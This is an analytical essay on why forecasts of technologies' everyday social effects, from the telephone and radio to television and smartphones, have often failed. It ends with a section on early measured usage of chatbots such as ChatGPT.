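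Forecasts of everyday effects suffer most from vagueness. "Television will bring the family together" could mean that family members will sit in the same room, talk more or like one another better. A judge could mark the forecast right on the first meaning and wrong on the second.

The people who score forecasts also know how things turned out. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who had been told how an obscure nineteenth-century war ended thought that ending had been more predictable than people who had not been told did. Someone scoring a 1967 forecast that people would have cheap communication at home in 2000 will find it hard not to read it as a forecast of the internet.

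Forecasters are often the most generous judges of their own forecasts. In 1997 Andy Hines and two colleagues published a book of forecasts for 2025. Twelve years later, in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines graded 107 of them himself, using labels such as "on track" and "needs a boost". He rated as on track a forecast that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66 percent of its 1990 level, though he conceded that this would not happen if present trends continued. He gave the same label to universal online voting in all advanced nations. Neither happened by 2025. To his credit, he published the list and his reasons, so anyone can check his grades.

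### The general record

Only one of the scoring studies directly compares forecasts of technologies with forecasts of their effects. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves. Technical experts did little or no better than others, and people who predicted continuity did about as well as those who predicted change.

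Wise's result fits the 1935 forecast of television, which described the device well but missed how it would change people's evenings. But some of the difference in accuracy between forecasts of machines and forecasts of effects could come from how they were scored. "Homes will have electric refrigerators" is easier to check than "refrigerators will change family life", and an unsure judge may well mark the second one wrong. Wise's "effects" also cover much more than daily habits. His result is good evidence that effects are harder to forecast than machines, but weak evidence of how much harder.

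The most closely studied set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts with backgrounds in science and industry independently rated each forecast. They used a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"), as described in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 percent met that standard.

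Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of them to come true, which would make them wildly overconfident, though he grants that the wording leaves some doubt. He also points out that nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so there is no way to tell whether 45 percent was impressive.

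About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, including one labeled "Lifestyle" in Albright's summary. Two of the four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication for homes and businesses, and satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers. The worst-rated included human hibernation. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. The successful forecasts, however, were about equipment, not what people would do with it.

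Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same book and passed only 12, or 37.5 percent. Her rules and her selection of forecasts both differed from Albright's, which explains the gap and shows how much a score depends on the scorer. About a third of all the forecasts that her team could check came true on time. Forecasts of population did best, at 41 percent, and forecasts of the economy did worst, at 18 percent. Technology forecasts scored 37 percent. Extending numerical trends worked better than asking experts.

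None of Mullins's six fields covers family life, leisure or customs. Her team also had to set aside more than 300 usable forecasts, partly for lack of time and partly because they couldn't find reliable records of what had happened. A forecast about bedtimes or dinner conversation would nearly always have been set aside too. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, found its results hard to learn from and was not convinced by its comparison with random guessing.

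Some forecasts of social effects have scored well. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst cited in The Wilson Quarterly, judged that about 80 percent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right and that 60 percent were extremely accurate. Wells foresaw limited-access freeways and the continuous city that now runs from Boston to Washington, which is an effect of transport on where people live. So at least some social effects can be forecast. But Crabtree was a single judge, and "at least partly right" is a lenient standard. People also still read *Anticipations* because so much of it came true, so its score doesn't show how accurate the average forecaster of 1901 was.

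### What people expected of the telephone

In the 1970s the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to score the forecasts people had made between 1876 and the Second World War about the telephone's social effects. They asked which forecasts were good, which were wrong and why.

Bell predicted the telephone's use remarkably well. In 1878 he wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company in London, describing wires from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. Many of his contemporaries expected the telephone to be a kind of radio. American Heritage describes a Hungarian telephone newspaper, begun in 1893, that sent news, stock prices, concerts and lectures by telephone to more than 6,000 subscribers. Its planners, like those of videotex, correctly predicted something people would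 want at home but not the device that would deliver it.

Other forecasters did worse. Journalists and reformers expected the telephone to defeat crime, a hope that neither its developers nor law enforcement experts had encouraged. The AT&T engineer John Carty made an excellent prediction of wireless telephony in 1891, but he also predicted that a world telephone system would require a common language and join all peoples in brotherhood.

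Elon University lists the main predictions that Pool recorded in his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*. People thought the telephone would help both the police and criminals, reduce loneliness, spoil the art of letter writing, let people move out of cities, change marketing and politics, take business from the post office and bring world peace. The university says these predictions match later ones about the internet almost exactly.

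That resemblance may mean that the early writers had foresight, but it could equally mean that their list would fit any medium that connects people. In that case, reading it in 1880 would have told people little about the telephone in particular. The two entries on crime also cancel each other out, as some entries in the 1933 radio list do.

Pool's group was more troubled that historians, social scientists and journalists had produced very few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects, even long after it had become ordinary. American Heritage quotes Pool's warning against scoring forecasts harshly: "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". Nobody can score a forecast that the telephone would reduce loneliness without a good study of its effect on loneliness.

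The sociologist Claude Fischer found in *America Calling* (1992) that American telephone companies promoted the telephone mainly for business and household errands, and for decades discouraged customers from using it just to chat. By the 1920s they had noticed that many customers wanted to chat, and began to advertise the telephone for that. Fischer also concluded that the telephone mostly helped people do more of what they already did, without much changing how they lived. If he is right, the journalists and reformers who expected dramatic change overestimated the telephone's effects, and the companies, which had the best technical foresight, were slow to recognise its most popular use in the home.

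### Governments and social scientists

In 1977 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent body that advises the Dutch government, published a survey of the country's next 25 years, based on expert studies of topics from energy and traffic to leisure and mass media. *The future revisited* (van der Duin, Hazeu and colleagues, 2006) reviewed those studies after the 25 years had passed. It was fairly critical of the council, although two of the four reviewers worked there.

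The survey had two versions, one with continued economic growth and one in which growth slowly stopped. The economy ended up closer to the growth version, which the reviewers considered a respectable result. The experts greatly overestimated the oil price. The no-growth version wrongly projected that car ownership in 2000 would be the same as in 1972, while the growth version overestimated driving and underestimated public transport. Actual travel ended up roughly midway between the two. The survey also put climate change on the Dutch agenda early.

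The reviewers could score these forecasts because there are records of car numbers and oil prices. Much of the rest lay somewhere between prediction and exploration, and they had no agreed standard for judging it. They also asked whether the topics had been well chosen, and thought a later survey would probably give technology, migration and security their own studies. Scoring usually ignores the choice of topics, so a survey can get every number right on a topic that no longer matters much and lose no marks for omitting one that does.

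The largest recent test avoids most hindsight problems because the forecasters submitted their predictions in advance. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues ran two tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (2023), on life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, political polarisation, ideological preferences, racial bias, and bias about gender and careers. Social scientists received past data on each subject and submitted a forecast for every month of the following year. The first tournament drew 86 teams and the second, six months later, 120.

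The organisers compared these forecasts with the combined guesses of 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical rules: taking the average of past values, assuming that next month will equal this month plus random variation, and drawing a straight line through past values. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public or the statistical rules. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

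In four companion studies, psychologists were similarly no better than laypeople at predicting how society would change after the outbreak of Covid-19. Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists’ accuracy in predicting societal change*, reports that psychologists' public predictions were often outside their field. Kara-Yakoubian was one of the many co-authors of the tournament study.

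These results are solid for one-year forecasts, but a year is a very short time for a diffuse effect to appear. Americans' time with friends in person, for example, fell only gradually after 2003. Someone who forecast "no change" that year would have looked accurate in a one-year tournament, with an error of about a minute and a half, but would have been off by 26 minutes after sixteen years. Forecasters in the tournaments also predicted where a measured trend was going, not what had caused it, so the results don't show whether social scientists can predict the effects of a particular technology.

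### Panels of experts

The best-known way to combine expert opinion is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed from the late 1940s. Organisers send a questionnaire to experts, who answer without seeing one another's replies. The organisers then summarise the replies statistically, send the summary back, and ask everyone to reconsider, usually for several rounds. Anonymity is supposed to stop a famous or loud panellist from dominating.

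RAND also published the harshest criticism of the Delphi method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). It compared the methods of about 150 Delphi studies with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Laymen and experts often gave indistinguishable answers. Organisers had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert, and they asked vague questions that invited snap judgements on difficult subjects. Sackman also doubted that the final agreement was real. A panellist who learns that most colleagues expect something by 1985 has a reason to move towards that date even if nobody has offered an argument for it. Sackman called the result "manipulated group suggestion". He recommended that governments and companies drop the method until someone could show that it worked.

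Sackman admitted that he had only suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with rival methods, which is a serious gap because a poor method may still be the best one available. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of experiments found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than groups that met face to face or the plain average of separate opinions. Most of those experiments used questions that researchers could check quickly, so the review doesn't settle how well Delphi performs over twenty years.

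The few checks on real long-range panels support Sackman. In Mullins's study, about one in six of the checkable predictions made by a 1964 RAND panel were right. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling (1977) asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. They had been too optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Forecasters may be lenient when judging their own work, as Hines was, so this verdict is more convincing than praise would have been.

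### Do warnings count as foresight?

Studies that score forecasts mostly cover people who said what would happen, but much of the writing about everyday effects comes from people who warned about what might go wrong. Radio prompted many such warnings, and they can look like accurate forecasts when a later study finds harm.

In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study in *The Journal of Pediatrics* of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and in films, which many of them consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more were more nervous and fearful, and ate and slept worse. Preston's comparison can't show whether the dramas made children nervous or whether nervous children, or children with troubled homes, sought them out.

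Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses Preston's study to argue that such alarms recur with every new medium. People worry about what a technology does to the young. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry and pass the question to scientists. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the device harms children in general. After some years they learn to ask which children are harmed and by which content, but by then the public has turned its attention to a newer technology.

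Orben's account of how alarms begin and end is convincing, and it is a reason to be suspicious of a warning that people have already made about novels, comics and television. But Orben also points out that alarms end for reasons other than evidence, so a forgotten warning may still have been true. Television largely replaced radio drama, so the children who had worried Preston stopped listening before anyone had settled whether it harmed them. Her concern about sleep is harder to dismiss. Later studies found modest losses of sleep with television and larger ones with broadband, so the repeated warnings about sleep were right at least some of the time, although none of those studies found anything like mass addiction.

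A few successful forecasts are not enough to show that a forecaster is accurate. Suppose a new device could have 40 effects on daily life, of which 8 turn out to be large. A critic warns about 30 of the 40, including 7 of the 8 large ones.

share of large effects caught = 7 ÷ 8 = 88 percent

share of warnings that were right = 7 ÷ 30 = 23 percent

Neither the 88 percent nor the 23 percent figure means much without a comparison. Someone who chose 30 effects at random would catch 6 of the large ones on average, and 7 or more about one time in three. A forecaster who warned about only 10 effects and caught 5 of the large ones would have missed more of them but shown much more skill.

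| Forecaster | Warnings | Large effects caught | Share of the 8 caught | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 30 | 7 | 88% | 23% |
| Random choice | 30 | 6 on average | 75% | 20% |
| Choosier forecaster | 10 | 5 | 63% | 50% |

Ogburn and Gilfillan's list of 150 effects of radio raises the same difficulty as the critic's 30 warnings. The difficulty is worse in practice because nobody knows how many effects a technology could have had. Historians find the warnings that people remember and the harms that researchers have measured, while warnings about things that never happened mostly remain unread in old newspapers. Critics also leave out good effects, such as the company radio gave a woman ironing alone.

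Whether the critic was useful depends on what others do with the warnings. If each warning leads to a ban or an expensive research programme, 23 false alarms are a lot to accept for 7 correct warnings. If each one adds a single question to a yearly survey, the false alarms take up a few minutes of each respondent's time, and the critic's long list may be more useful than the choosier forecaster's short one, which would have missed 3 of the 8 large effects.

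## Why are everyday effects so often missed?

Someone had predicted most of the effects that researchers later found for radio, television, the internet and smartphones, but usually without estimating how large they would be. Perhaps nobody could have predicted more at the time, in which case money is better spent on measuring habits after a device goes on sale. Or perhaps forecasters were paying attention to the wrong things, and it would help to change who does the forecasting and what sponsors ask them.

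In his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have unforeseen consequences. People often lack the knowledge to predict what their actions will lead to, and they may have to decide before they can get it. They make errors, especially by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want one result so badly that they ignore the others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Sometimes their values oblige them to act regardless of the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change what people do. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged the unions that relieved some of it.

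Marx's problem may have a small parallel in radio. By 1933 colleges and parents were making rules against late listening. If the rules worked, any warnings about sleepless students that prompted them would look alarmist today.

Merton argued from examples and did not test how often each cause operates. He wrote about people who act with a purpose, such as reformers and governments. People who bought television sets did not mean to change when the country went to bed, and no single purchase changed it. So his ideas fit sponsors and forecasters better than the millions of small choices that produce a diffuse effect.

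### Uses nobody designed

Few people in the mobile industry expected teenagers to prefer typing on a number pad to talking. Tom Vanderbilt writes in Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* (2015) that engineers first meant texting for test messages. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since some of the engineers who wrote the mobile standard in the 1980s had messages between people in mind. Vanderbilt's other example is Instagram, which began as a Yelp-style app called Burbn with photographs as an afterthought.

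Companies offered the telephone and the French Minitel for information or errands, but customers wanted conversation. A forecaster who reasons from the designer's purpose will miss effects like these.

Unforeseen uses can't explain most of the missed effects, though. Families used television for evening entertainment, as broadcasters intended, and children went to bed later. Forecasters who missed the change in bedtimes had still correctly predicted how families would use television.

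A forecaster can also know what a machine does without knowing what people will do with the time it frees. The social psychologists Nina Hansen and Tom Postmes, whom Vanderbilt quotes, point out that the washing machine could have changed relations between men and women. Instead, many middle-class women took over work that their servants had done.

### Effects that depend on the neighbours

Another possible excuse for forecasters, based on Ogburn's remark that one car has no social effect, is that there was nothing to see until most people had the device. This is true of only some effects.

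Messaging needs both people to be connected. If a fifth of the population has the device, and ownership is spread at random, then

0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of pairs can message each other.

If 90 percent of people own a communication device, 81 percent of random pairs can use it to reach each other. That share is much lower when few people own one. Friends tend to buy the same things, so this calculation underestimates the early share for pairs who know each other, but the general pattern probably explains why internet use was linked to more loneliness in Pittsburgh in 1995 than a few years later.

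A weekly game of bridge works the other way, because it needs all four players to be willing to come out. With the same fifth of people owning a television,

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 percent of foursomes include at least one owner.

Some owners will keep playing, but a habit that depends on everyone taking part can start to weaken when only one person in five owns a set.

Effects inside the home depend little on the neighbours. Children's time with mass media roughly doubled when their own family bought a television, and the Norwich children were going to bed later within a year or so. Because early owners changed a good deal, the delay doesn't excuse forecasters in general. A researcher could have measured some of television's effects on evenings in 1949 from a few hundred families.

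### One cause among many

Because many causes converge on the same institution, Ogburn expected an invention's share of the influence to shrink, in his example from a quarter of one change to a tenth of the next. The sum is odd. He adds the four causes of the first change to the six new ones, as though all ten pressed directly on the second change. If the first change is only one of six influences on the second, the shares should multiply, and the original invention is left with

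1/4 × 1/6 = 1 part in 24

The invention's share shrinks quickly in both versions, though neither figure is a measurement. Ogburn compared an invention to a billiard ball that strikes another ball, which strikes another, until the force is spent. According to Godin, Ogburn thought social scientists had been slow to appreciate derivative effects because they could hardly trace the influence of a single invention.

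Ogburn also called derivative effects greater than immediate ones. This can be true even if an invention causes only a small part of each derivative effect, because a tenth of a very large change can be bigger than the whole of a small one. If families in a country come to have two fewer children on average, and an invention is responsible for a tenth of that drop, it has reduced births by one child for every five families.

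The Brazilian soap operas are the best evidence against relying on this rule. Births are several causal steps from a television signal, and schooling, contraception, wages and city life were also pushing them down at the time. Researchers still found that the chance of a birth fell 5 percent when the signal arrived. The other causes made the effect harder to isolate, but Globo's uneven expansion solved much of that problem. Dilution is also a weak excuse for missing immediate effects, such as a later bedtime, which is only a step or two from having a set in the living room.

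### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is young. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Failed technology management* (van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024). By the time the consequences are clear, in his view, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

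One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from unpaved roads. He did not think the commissioners were fools, since dust was the problem that people could see and do something about.

Smartphones seem to fit Collingridge's argument well. Australia's age limit for social media came eighteen years after the first iPhone, by which time many teenagers were already arranging their friendships online. But his claim about early ignorance is too strong as a general rule. Writers in the 1930s foresaw late nights and lonely viewers, though they could not have said how many minutes or how many people. His argument therefore explains why forecasts lacked the size of effects much better than it explains why they left some effects out.

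Leaded petrol shows that change can be slow even when people are warned early. American companies began selling it in 1923, and doctors, including the industrial physician Alice Hamilton, were warning about it by 1925. Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so in 2021.

The colour televisions with an X-ray fault are evidence against the other half of the dilemma, since General Electric could still correct them after families had taken them home. This example probably would not have troubled Collingridge, who concluded that societies should prefer technologies that are easy to correct and look hard for mistakes while correction is still possible. A diffuse effect whose size was measured early would have been a stronger challenge to his argument, but none of the four technologies had one.

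### Four guesses in a row

Even a sensible forecaster will usually be wrong about an effect, because the forecast depends on several guesses and all of them have to be right. Take someone in 1935 who says that television will make families talk less. The probabilities here are invented, and each assumes that the earlier guesses were correct:

- most families get a television: 0.7
- they use it mainly for entertainment in the evening: 0.5
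- this use changes how much they talk to each other: 0.5
- the change is a fall and not a rise: 0.6

The chance that the whole forecast is right is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.105

or about one in ten. None of the guesses is foolish, and the one about the device is quite good. A forecaster who stopped after the first line would be right 70 percent of the time, which is one reason why forecasts of machines can look so much better than forecasts of evenings. If the forecast must also give a size that is right to within a factor of two, and the chance of that is 0.4, the total falls to about 4 percent.

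This sort of multiplication can mislead, because it counts only one route to the result. Families might have talked less even if they had used television mainly for news or lessons. Suppose the fall is equally likely whatever people watch. Then the guess about the main use drops out, and the chance doubles:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which forecasts artificial intelligence by multiplying a chain of this kind, also warns that to show a technology won't arrive, a forecaster has to rule out every possible version of it, including those nobody has imagined yet. The videotex forecast of 1982 illustrates this, because several of the changes it described arrived without videotex.

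A forecaster does better to name the habit that may change and to say as little as possible about how the technology would change it. Without knowing what a screen in the home would show, someone in 1935 could have predicted that it might keep children up late.

This chain of guesses fits Wise's finding that predictions of effects were less accurate than predictions of technologies. The explanation would look wrong if a larger study scored both kinds of prediction equally strictly and found no difference. Nobody seems to have scored each guess in a set of forecasts separately, which would show where forecasts usually go wrong.

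### New machines, same people

Forecasters' own assumptions can also mislead them. Vanderbilt relays a futurist's description of a 1960s film about the office of the future, which got the technology roughly right, including something like a fax machine, but showed no women in the office. The omission is odd because most American clerical workers were women by 1960. The film-makers may have expected machines to replace the typists and not imagined women in the other jobs. This is a second-hand anecdote about one film, so it can't show how common the mistake was.

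Ogburn made a similar mistake that is better documented. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* reproduces the sociologist Daniel Bell's comments on *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which Ogburn published with two colleagues in 1946. The book considers 21 areas of life and predicts that aviation will probably reduce the number of births slightly. Families had put off having children to buy a car, so some would presumably do the same to buy an aeroplane. The reasoning about money and children is reasonable, but Ogburn assumed that the households of 1946 would buy aeroplanes as they had bought cars, and hardly any ever did. American births rose by about a third between 1945 and 1947, for reasons unrelated to aviation.

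Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt describe a similar error about flying cars, which promoters hope will relieve traffic jams. In a 2019 study, some focus group members pointed out that the automation flying cars need would probably do a lot to relieve congestion if engineers put it into ordinary cars. Congestion may therefore no longer be a problem by the time flying cars are ready.

To work out why such forecasts fail, the Dutch researchers Frank Geels and Wim Smit reviewed old expectations of how information technology would affect traffic. Their paper, *Failed technology futures* (2000), identifies seven features that point to pitfalls, several of which apply to how people spend their evenings as well as how they travel. Forecasters tended to assume that a new technology would simply replace an old one, and that people had a fixed stock of activities to get through. They also thought too narrowly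 about function, as if people went shopping only to obtain goods. On those assumptions, a telephone call removes a journey and nothing else changes. *Wenn Telekommunikation den Verkehr so gut ersetzen kann*, a German study of telecommunications and traffic, mentions letters and articles in the London press of 1879 that already speculated about calls replacing face-to-face meetings.

Formal methods can have the same faults. *Socio-Technical Scenarios as a tool for Transition Policy* (Elzen, Geels and colleagues, 2002) criticizes conventional forecasting for extrapolating too much from the past, treating consumer preferences as fixed, and studying each technology in isolation. The last fault matters for smartphones, because much of what keeps people awake on them is video and social media, which other companies developed separately.

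Forecasters did sometimes expect culture to change, however. Sarnoff expected the highest cultural level in history, the videotex researchers expected referendums to replace parties, and many people expected world peace. Perhaps forecasters imagine changes in institutions but not in households. Or perhaps they imagine large changes easily and small ones hardly at all, which would fit the evidence equally well. *Let's Talk Futures* (2025), a review of research on how people use computers, describes an argument that visions of the future in that field encourage false confidence, because technology seems to advance in a straight line and so its social consequences seem easy to predict too.

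*Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) describes how social scientists now make testable predictions about which technologies people will adopt, which uses they will find morally acceptable, and how opinion on them will move. In 2019, for example, Pontus Strimling and colleagues compared changes in American opinion on dozens of moral issues over about four decades. They found that opinion had generally moved towards the side that people could better defend with arguments about harm and fairness. A rule like that can be used to predict the direction of change, and most people who wrote about television had nothing similar. But it only covers what people approve of, and people can disapprove of phones at dinner and still look at them.

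### Guessing one's own future tastes

Psychologists have tested whether people can imagine wanting something different from what they want now. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) called the usual failure projection bias, and wrote it as a formula:

predicted liking = (1 − α) × actual future liking + α × liking if tastes stayed as they are now

If α is 0, people predict their future tastes perfectly, and if it is 1, they assume their tastes will never change. People in between expect their tastes to change but underestimate how much.

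Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen demonstrated this neatly in 1998. They asked about 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be either hungry or full. The workers were also either hungry or full when they chose. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar.

| When choosing | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
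|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

The difference between the columns shows that the workers knew their appetite would change. But their present appetite also affected their choice, though it should not have mattered for a snack a week away. The gap between 78 and 56 percent is about two fifths of the gap between 78 and 26, so workers who had just eaten were roughly two fifths of the way towards choosing as if they would still be full. For hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full, the figure is about three tenths.

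The bias also appears outside experiments, in a weaker form. Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather clothes. Customers were about 4 percent more likely to return an item if they ordered it on a day that was 30°F colder.

Across several studies, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change over the next one. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less than 40-year-olds said they had. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to believe that they have only just become who they will always be.

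In a smaller study, 170 people put a price on a concert. Some imagined seeing their current favourite band in ten years and would pay $129 on average. That was 61 percent more than the $80 others would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

Some of that gap may have other causes. Expecting 2 percent annual inflation would by itself raise $80 to about $98 over ten years, and the favourite band of ten years ago may be past its best. The main result could also be skewed if people exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this for personality against a separate survey that had tested about 3,800 Americans twice, roughly a decade apart. The measured changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted.

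It is less certain that any of this explains bad technology forecasts. The participants were predicting changes in themselves, and someone who is sure of always loving the same band may still expect the neighbours' tastes to change. No experiment appears to show that people with a stronger illusion make worse forecasts about society. The organiser of a forecasting tournament could test this by giving forecasters the Quoidbach questions beforehand and comparing their answers with their scores. If the two were unrelated, the illusion would be unlikely to explain bad forecasts.

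### What sponsors ask

Most long-range forecasts need sponsors, and few sponsors want to know about everyday matters such as dinner. Baran's panel on home information services produced a figure in dollars. In 1971 AT&T, which sold telephone lines, expected every American to work from home by 1990. Salomon, in *Technological change and social forecasting*, found that forecasts typically overestimated how many people would telecommute. He blamed various interests, the attractiveness of the idea, and a habit of stressing the technology over the social conditions that determine whether people take it up.

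Some of these statements may not have been meant to be accurate. *Functions and failures*, by Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, describes how scientists and engineers use promises to attract support and money, and cites an argument that they tend to underrate how far success depends on human behaviour. Geels and Smit add that expectations help to shape the technology itself, so sweeping early promises are a normal part of development. An engineer who promises investors a screen in every home is trying to bring that about, and has little reason to mention other effects it may have on home life. *Technology Futures*, from the German engineering academy acatech, recommends that anyone who publishes such a vision of the future disclose the values and interests behind it.

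Public funding also narrows the questions forecasters study. Geels and Smit first did their survey for the Dutch transport ministry, so the 1997 version, *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer*, is about the information society's influence on traffic. That was a reasonable question for a transport ministry, but few governments have had a ministry concerned with how people spend their evenings.

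Commercial interest explains why forecasts lean towards enthusiasm and large markets, but it can't explain most of the missed everyday effects. Ogburn and Gilfillan worked for a presidential committee with no products to sell, and they rarely estimated the size of effects either. Pew and Elon University were not selling phones when they asked about 2020. A fair test would compare forecasts of one technology from the same year, grouped by who paid for them. The evidence for television is suggestive but very limited. The 1945 soldiers' pamphlet, from a body of historians, mentions curtains, furniture and cancelled trips to the cinema, while Sarnoff wrote about culture and education.

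### Who does the forecasting

Most of the writers in these histories were engineers, executives, professors or journalists, and until recently most of them were men. A person who has never been alone in a house all day with small children may not think of radio as company, or of television as a babysitter. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) describes how researchers and developers are increasingly expected to imagine the consequences of their own systems. This trend could narrow the group further.

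The evidence that a wider group would forecast better is mixed. Ogburn and Gilfillan, two male sociologists, did list pleasanter housework as an effect. In the scoring studies, experts and ordinary people often did about equally well, which suggests that swapping one for the other would not improve accuracy much. But those studies only scored answers to questions already chosen. A wider group could be much better at noticing effects, even if it were no better at estimating their size. Researchers could test this by asking mothers at home, night-shift workers and engineers to list the effects of the same new device, then counting how many of the effects found later were on each group's list.

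### Questions with a closing date

People who score forecasts prefer questions that pass what decision analysts call the clairvoyance test, meaning that a clairvoyant who could see the future but made no judgements about it could answer them. "Will more than half of American homes have a television by the end of 1955?" passes, but "Will television weaken family life?" fails because answering it requires a judgement.

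The requirement keeps out vague forecasts, but pushes forecasters towards questions about sales, prices and release dates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run many forecasting tournaments, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that are easiest to score are often not the ones that matter most.

Forecasts of everyday effects can be scored when those effects are measured regularly. For example, the question "Will Americans report less than 30 minutes a day with friends in person in the 2030 time-use survey?" can be scored because the government has run the same diary survey since 2003. In 1935 there was no comparable series, so nobody could have written an equivalent question about conversation. The lack of records is therefore one cause of the lack of forecasts. If this explanation is right, forecasters should now be writing more questions about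 time with friends than about how often people daydream, which nobody records every year.

### Is it only hindsight?

A sceptic can object that all these effects look foreseeable only because everyone knows what happened. The objection has good experimental support. In 1975, Fischhoff asked readers about an obscure 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Readers who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that ending 38 percent, against 21 percent among those who were told nothing. In a later experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they could not.

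Anyone who reads Arnheim's 1935 essay today knows that club meetings declined, just as Fischhoff's readers knew the outcome of what they read about. That knowledge probably makes Arnheim sound more precise than he was.

The objection that these effects are obvious only in hindsight is strongest for effects that nobody listed. Two examples are online dating leading fewer couples to meet through friends, and soap operas about small families lowering births in Brazil. In 1990, someone might reasonably have given either idea a few percent chance of being right. These effects were "missed" only in the sense that no forecast of them has turned up.

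Where a dated document exists, hindsight matters less. Ogburn and Gilfillan wrote about late hours in 1933, and nothing that later readers know can have put the sentence there. But historians still choose which sentences to quote, and they know which ones came true. Suppose a critic in 1935 made ten separate forecasts, each with the one-in-ten chance from the television example. The chance that at least one comes true is

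1 − 0.895¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

or two in three. A reader who later meets only the successful one will think the critic was a prophet. Scoring whole documents, as Mullins's team did, removes this error, and so does giving the forecasts to judges who don't know the outcomes.

Judges who don't already know the outcome are hard to find for television, but easier to find for a device that most people have forgotten. A researcher could describe the Minitel terminal as its planners did around 1980 to young people outside France, and ask what its users probably did with it. These volunteers grew up with messaging, which would give them an advantage the planners lacked. If most still answered that people looked up telephone numbers and train times, the planners' failure to foresee messaging would be more understandable.

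## Which everyday effects of AI have been measured so far?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so researchers have had four years to look for its everyday effects. Four years after the first iPhone, Pew was still asking experts to predict how constant connection would affect teenagers. Researchers began running randomised trials sooner with chatbots, but most of those trials lasted weeks at most, and several of the strongest results cover a single profession or group of users.

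### How many people use chatbots, and for what

The first detailed count was *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and several universities. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, and more than 70 percent of the messages were unrelated to work. About half of the messages asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked the chatbot to produce something, such as an email, and 11 percent mostly expressed views or feelings. ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

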